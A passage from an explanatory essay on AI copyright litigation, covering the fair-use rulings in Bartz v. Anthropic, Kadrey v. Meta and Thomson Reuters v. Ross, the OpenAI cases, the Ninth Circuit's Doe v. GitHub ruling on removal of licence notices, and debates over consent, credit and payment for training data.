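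The judge held that training was fair use, and called it "exceedingly transformative". He also held that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was fair use, because the company had only replaced its paper copies with more convenient digital ones. Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, reproduces the judge's summary. But the judge held that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic had downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis in 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022, knowing that both collections were pirated.

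Alsup went further in a passage quoted in *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). He considered piracy of books that were otherwise available "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the pirate immediately used the copies for a transformative purpose and then discarded them. He did not have to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept the books even after deciding never to train on them again.

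He sided with the developers on licence fees. He wrote that a market for training licences might develop, but that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", as quoted by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. He also dismissed the fear of competing books, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many writers.

The ruling supports what Butterick and Saveri say about shadow libraries and rejects what they say about training. The shadow library ruling was expensive for Anthropic, which later settled, but its reach is limited. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of each book, scans it and trains on it owes the author nothing beyond the price of that copy. The result also depended on the fact that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, so an author whose book a model reproduces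 could bring a stronger case.

### *Kadrey v. Meta* and market dilution

Chhabria ruled two days later in the case that Butterick had helped to bring. He too found training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he disagreed with Alsup about the market. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that Chhabria rejected the comparison with student writers. In his view, teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing books in very little time.

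His own theory was market dilution, in which AI output can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copies a particular book. He did not expect this to affect well-known writers much. But Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quotes a passage in which he says it could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". He thought authors would often win on this ground if they had good evidence.

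The authors suing Meta lost after arguing that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that they had lost licence fees. The first argument failed because nobody could get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books. Chhabria rejected the second as circular. On market dilution, he wrote that the plaintiffs "never so much as mentioned it in their complaint", nor in their own motion for summary judgment, and that they had offered no meaningful evidence of it. He concluded that Meta was entitled to win "on this record" (quoted in Sookman, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025), he said the plaintiffs' lawyers had left him "no choice".

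The omission is odd, because Butterick had raised the danger himself. On the January 2023 site about Stable Diffusion, he warned that the program could flood the market with an essentially unlimited number of infringing images and permanently damage the market for art. His warning closely resembles Chhabria's theory, but it relied on the failed claim that every output is a derivative work, whereas dilution applies to output that infringes nothing. Several firms represented the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, so Butterick may not have been responsible for the failure to develop the theory.

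Dilution also has serious problems. Copyright gives authors a right against copying, and the law ordinarily encourages competition from new, different books. Sag adds that an individual right is a poor fit for a collective harm. If Meta had left one novel out of its training data, Llama could have flooded the market just as well, so its author would struggle to show that copying the novel made any difference. The usual answer is that courts applying the fourth factor consider what would happen if this kind of copying became widespread, which lets them consider all the books together. Even then, the authors would need to show how much of the added competition comes from training on copyrighted books, since a model trained on licensed and public-domain text could also produce plenty of novels.

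ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) described the judge's prediction that most such training would be illegal as dicta, meaning remarks that are not needed for the decision and are not binding. The decision was also narrow, covering only 13 authors and not a class.

On 27 June 2025 Chhabria also dismissed the authors' Section 1202 claim in *Kadrey*, because the copying was fair use. Butterick and his colleagues had built the Copilot complaint around the same kind of claim to avoid a fair use defence.

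That left the claim about shadow libraries, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Meta wins narrow fair use battle on behalf of AI developers*. The plaintiff authors alleged that Meta had distributed pirated books as well as downloaded them, since file-sharing software normally uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in May that a group of publishers including Elsevier had since brought a broader case against Meta and its chief executive, with a complaint shaped by the two 2025 rulings. The complaint alleges that Meta trained on more than 267 terabytes of material and makes lawful sourcing one of its main issues.

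### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

A federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time on 29 September 2026, and it ruled against the AI company, Ross Intelligence. Ross had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. A contractor for Ross used thousands of headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with better and worse passages from judgments. Ross's system learned from the memos which passages answer which questions.

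Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the Third Circuit that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross argued that its copying was only an intermediate step, because its users never saw a headnote. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, recounts that the judges looked at the purpose of that step and found that Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". They also noted that Ross could have written its own questions from about ten million free judgments, and that although using the headnotes was easier, "ease is not a justification for copying".

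They treat Google Books much as Butterick does. Google's search tool had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted its customers to leave Westlaw, and some law firms did.

The three decisions came out as follows on the four factors.

| Factor | *Bartz*, training copies | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
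| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Slightly for fair use |
| Amount | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Market | For fair use | For fair use, on the evidence | Against |

In each case, the nature of the work favoured the side that lost, and the court's finding on the amount taken followed its finding on purpose. Ross lost on the amount taken, the third factor, despite arguing that it had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, while Meta won on that factor even though it had copied whole books.

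Whether *Ross* helps authors depends on how similar a chatbot is to a book. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) treats the ruling as a threat to AI developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the ruling harms fair use. The reasoning about purpose hurts any developer that relies on training being a hidden technical step. But Ross copied a rival's material to build a replacement for that rival's product, and its system generated no text. A language model that writes computer code, answers medical questions and occasionally drafts a novel has no single purpose that matches a novelist's. Its developer can also argue that it needed to copy, which Ross could not, because no free supply of modern prose compares to the ten million judgments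 available to Ross.

### The OpenAI litigation

The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Since April 2025, his court has jointly handled a dozen cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and Butterick's clients. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. EFF supports OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance supports the plaintiffs, and Sag and Samuelson formally support neither. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

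He has more to consider than Chhabria had. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), in October 2025 he let the authors pursue claims about ChatGPT's output and about downloads from shadow libraries. On the same day, a magistrate judge found that OpenAI had given up its right to keep secret its lawyers' communications about why it deleted two datasets of books from Library Genesis. Butterick and Saveri could previously say only that such books "likely" came from pirate sites.

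This time, dilution is also in dispute. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that several briefs attack the theory. Sag concedes in his brief that indirect substitution for an author's expression may count as market harm in some circumstances, and that a developer's failure to obtain lawful access to a work may count too. Unlike Alsup, he would weigh piracy under the fourth factor rather than treat it as a separate use.

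Stein has to follow the appeals court in New York, which decided both *Authors Guild v. Google* and *Texaco*, but he isn't bound by the California decisions or *Ross*. OpenAI needs him to find that training is closer to Google's scanning than to Texaco's photocopying, and the authors need him to find the opposite.

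## What Butterick says creators are owed, and the 2026 ruling on credit

Butterick's complaint that AI companies take work without consent, credit or compensation implies three demands. Consent would mean asking the copyright owner before copying, credit would mean passing on the author's name and licence terms with whatever the model reproduces, and compensation would normally mean a licence fee. A developer could meet some of these demands without meeting the others. For example, if a law let anyone train on any book for a fixed price, developers would pay authors without asking them. An illustrator could also agree to free use in return for credit.

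The artists and novelists Butterick represents gave no permission, while open-source programmers gave theirs in advance and without payment, usually on condition that they be credited. Credit is in effect what these programmers get in return for their work, so the Copilot case was mostly about credit.

### Tracing code to its source

In his June 2022 essay, Butterick described how Copilot could meet that condition. Licence information would stay attached to each piece of code as it passed through the model. A user could then see where each part of the finished code came from and under which licence, or ask for a function built only from MIT-licensed sources. He compared this to the chain of custody that lets a court trust evidence. Users would still have to check the terms of each licence.

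Butterick anticipated the objection that models cannot preserve such information, and answered that the limits of current systems need not be permanent. His answer is more a hope than a design, because models don't keep a source label on each piece of code, and a routine line they produce may be influenced slightly by thousands of files.

Comparing the output with the training data afterwards is more practical, and GitHub has built something similar. Saveri, Young and colleagues (2025) describe a Copilot feature that detects duplicated code and links to the missing notices in *Appellants' Reply Brief*, which Butterick also signed. They cite the feature as an admission that Copilot reproduces other people's code. It is also the closest thing to what Butterick asked for in 2022. Such a tool cannot credit anyone for code that resembles no particular source, though it is doubtful that anyone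 is owed credit for that code.

Credit alone would not satisfy every licence. A company that wants to keep its own code private has to leave GPL code out of the programs it distributes, so it would need both Butterick's licence filter and his list of sources.

Butterick expected regulators to require this kind of tracing, probably in the EU first. In a 2023 note, he took a European proposal for mandatory dataset transparency as confirmation. The proposal confirms only part of his prediction, because a public description of the training data does not connect any output to its source.

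Butterick did not want programmers to forbid AI training in their licences. Besides his objections about the open-source ethos and better-behaved systems, he thought it self-defeating for programmers to obstruct technological progress, which is one of the reasons to publish code openly. His legal analysis supplies another reason. If training is fair use, the exception overrides the licence and the ban has no effect. If it isn't, a developer who ignores the licence's credit condition is already in breach, so a ban would matter only for developers who give credit.

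Butterick moved his own projects off GitHub after the Software Freedom Conservancy called on programmers to leave. The move was more a protest than a way to refuse consent, because anyone can still copy public code from another site.

### Credit as a legal claim

US copyright law gives most authors no general right to be named. A programmer who wants to enforce credit would most obviously rely on the licence, since copying code without the required notice may be infringement. But an infringement suit would have invited a fair-use defence, which the lawyers suing over Copilot were trying to avoid.

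Section 1202 seemed to offer a way round this. Congress passed it in 1998, when copyright owners feared mass piracy online. It forbids people to intentionally remove or alter copyright management information, or to distribute works knowing that someone has removed it. Either act breaks the law only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement.

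The size of the possible damages worried some on the programmers' own side. The day after the first filing, Software Freedom Conservancy's *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022) asked the anonymous plaintiffs to endorse its principles for enforcing the GPL, which require that enforcement "never prioritize financial gain". The Conservancy also asked GitHub to retract its "incorrect claim" of fair use. It had talked to Butterick and the Saveri firm before they sued, and understood the plaintiffs' wish to move quickly. But it warned that even a victory could be a loss for open-source licensing if the remedies didn't correct GitHub's behaviour.

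That was a reasonable worry about a class action, which could end up binding nearly everyone who has published open-source code. A settlement might pay each of them a small sum, which their licences never required, while Copilot continued to omit the notices that credit them.

### The dispute over identical copies

In 2024 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the Section 1202 claim because the programmers gave no example of Copilot producing an identical copy of a work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed to hear an early appeal on whether Section 1202 applies only to identical copies.

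The programmers' lawyers answered with the example of a thief who steals a book, tears out the copyright page and the last chapter, and sells the rest. The thief's copy is not identical to the original, they argued, but nobody would doubt that the thief removed the copyright information. Saveri and colleagues added that requiring identical copies would reward concealment, because a company could strip the notices and then change some line breaks. They alleged that Copilot's small variations were deliberate. They also reported that Copilot had reproduced one plaintiff's comments along with his code, which is good evidence that the code came from his files.

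GitHub and OpenAI had argued for the strict rule before Tigar, but on appeal they conceded that a copy need not be completely identical. They now treated differences between the copy and the original as strong evidence that nobody had removed anything. EFF continued to defend the strict rule. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge*, McSherry and Noble (2025) argued that Section 1202 refers to "works" and "copies of works", and that one can only remove something from a work that already exists. They added that Congress could have covered similar excerpts and adaptations but did not, and that reading the statute to cover them would create a free-standing right of attribution that Congress never enacted.

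EFF's other concern was the cost of lawsuits. A plaintiff can bring a Section 1202 claim without registering the copyright or proving ownership, and the statutory damages are high. In one case, a court awarded $500,000 for eleven uses of one photograph. McSherry and Noble listed uses that courts had found fair but that might have faced a second claim under the programmers' reading, including image search, a band's remix of street art and a school choir's arrangement of a song. They accepted that most fair users would eventually win, but argued that many would settle first, because fair use often takes a trial to establish, whereas a judge can compare two works at the start of a case.

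Even the eventual win was in some doubt. Authors Alliance (2025), which represents authors who want their work widely read, was unsure whether fair use is a defence to these claims. EFF thought it was, because the statute covers only removal without the authority of the owner "or the law", and Chhabria had taken the same view in *Kadrey*.

The programmers denied that they wanted a right of attribution. When GitHub raised the example of fan fiction based on *Twilight*, the programmers' lawyers replied that someone who writes a vampire romance inspired by the books owes no notice, but someone who gets hold of the author's manuscript, deletes the title page and then rewrites the story has removed a notice.

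The programmers were right that identity is a poor test. The stolen book shows that a copy can lose its notice and also change in other ways, and EFF defended the rule largely as a convenient filter. But in both of the programmers' examples, a person starts with a marked copy and removes the mark. That is much closer to an engineer deleting notices from code files before training than to a model generating code in answer to a prompt. The examples were a good analogy for a claim about training, but in the trial court the programmers had argued mostly about outputs.

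### *Doe v. GitHub*

The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026), writing for a panel of three judges, found that the programmers had standing to sue but upheld the dismissal. GitHub and OpenAI had argued that the risk of Copilot reproducing these particular programmers' code was speculative. The judges held that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.

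The judges then rejected the claim about outputs because, on the programmers' own account, Copilot does not "remove" notices from copies of existing works. It creates "new works that never contained that information". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief for the defendants, quotes the resulting test in its *Doe v. Github* (2026). Plaintiffs must allege facts showing removal or alteration, not just that a "similar or derivative work" lacks the notice. Similarity can still serve as circumstantial evidence of removal, so the judges did not simply adopt Tigar's rule.

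The statute is about what someone did to the notice, so Copilot's output can be called new even though the complaint described some of it as essentially verbatim, which is not what "new" ordinarily means. A program can produce an unlawful copy of a work without ever having had a marked copy to remove the notice from. In that case, the owner's natural claim is ordinary infringement, against which the developer can plead fair use.

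The programmers also claimed that the companies stripped the notices from the code before or during training. The judges declined to consider this claim because the programmers had forfeited it. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they had not given the court enough notice that they meant to pursue it. Their lawyers had argued that the claim was in the complaint, which noted that early versions of Copilot sometimes printed licence notices and later ones did not. The lawyers suggested that the companies might have stopped the notices from appearing by deleting them from the training data. That is plausible, but a company could also have filtered them from the output. Other plaintiffs may still get a ruling if they plead this claim from the start and can find out what the engineers did.

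EFF welcomed the decision the same day. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) called it a big win for "internet users and programmers", though the losing side were also programmers. CCIA overstated the result when it announced that the court had saved AI training and adopted CCIA's position, which included the argument that training on public code is fair use. The judges decided what counts as removing a notice. They did not reach the claim about training or decide fair use.

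The ruling does make Section 1202 less useful to people suing over AI output. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), Anthropic cited it the next day against music publishers suing over song lyrics, in a case with a hearing set for 21 October. The decision may also disappoint some people who opposed the programmers' reading but still want AI systems to give credit. Authors Alliance (2026), reporting on an attribution workshop, called Section 1202 badly drafted and poorly suited to the kind of credit the participants wanted. Many participants also doubted the identical-copy test but were confident that courts needed some early filter.

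### The contract claims

Two breach-of-contract claims remain in the case and were not part of the appeal. In one, the plaintiffs allege that the companies broke the open-source licences by reproducing code without the required credit. LWN's *Judge dismisses majority of GitHub Copilot copyright claims* (2024) describes the other only as a breach of contract. In the original complaint, the contract claims not based on the licences concerned GitHub's own policies.

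The licence claim is now the most direct route to credit. The companies objected that a duty to give credit is a condition of a copyright licence and not a contractual promise, so the programmers should have sued for infringement. The Decoder reported that Tigar held that earlier cases did not rule out a contract claim, even if the terms were closer to conditions.

The programmers will find it harder to get money. The $9 billion estimate in the original complaint relied on statutory damages under Section 1202, and according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*, Tigar also dismissed the requests for unjust enrichment and punitive damages. Ordinary contract damages compensate for a loss, and the loss from a missing name is hard to value when the author gave the software away. An order to supply the notices would be worth more to the programmers and come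 closer to what the Conservancy wanted.

News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no petition for a rehearing and no ruling on either contract claim.

### Permission and payment

For books and pictures, consent and compensation usually go together because the owner gives permission in return for a fee. EFF objects that a duty to license training data would favour large companies, which already hold large collections of data or can afford to buy access, unlike start-ups, universities and volunteer projects. The rule could then protect the biggest developers from competition, even though it was meant to restrain them.

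The programmers' lawyers, Saveri and colleagues, responded to the general complaint that copyright obstructs AI by pointing to existing deals. They wrote that AI is "perfectly able to thrive while respecting copyright law", and that the defendants had recently signed licensing agreements with News Corp, the Associated Press and Reddit. These deals show that OpenAI can pay for material and still grow. They do not rebut EFF's argument, because each is between a very large developer and an organisation that controls a great deal of text. They also do little for individual creators, since a deal with Reddit, for example, pays the company that hosts the posts and need not pay or credit the people who wrote them.

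A compulsory licence in the strict sense, where the law sets the price and owners cannot refuse, might help smaller developers if the price depended on the developer's revenue. It would also save them from having to find millions of owners. But it would compensate creators without requiring their consent, so an artist who did not want a generator trained on her pictures could not stop it.

A developer can pay authors a large sum without paying for training, as Anthropic did in its $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz*. Other lawyers reached the settlement after Alsup ruled that training was fair use but keeping a library of pirated books was not. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. That was far fewer than the seven million files Anthropic had downloaded, partly because the class covered only books with a registered copyright.

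The authors' leverage came from the piracy. Statutory damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, so the $3,000 reflects what Anthropic stood to lose at trial and is weak evidence of what a training licence is worth. The settlement covered Anthropic's past conduct, but it did not license future training or release claims about Claude's output.

Some authors opted out rather than take the money, and a group of them is still suing. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that Anthropic wants the court to reject the group's amended claims as too late under copyright's three-year time limit.
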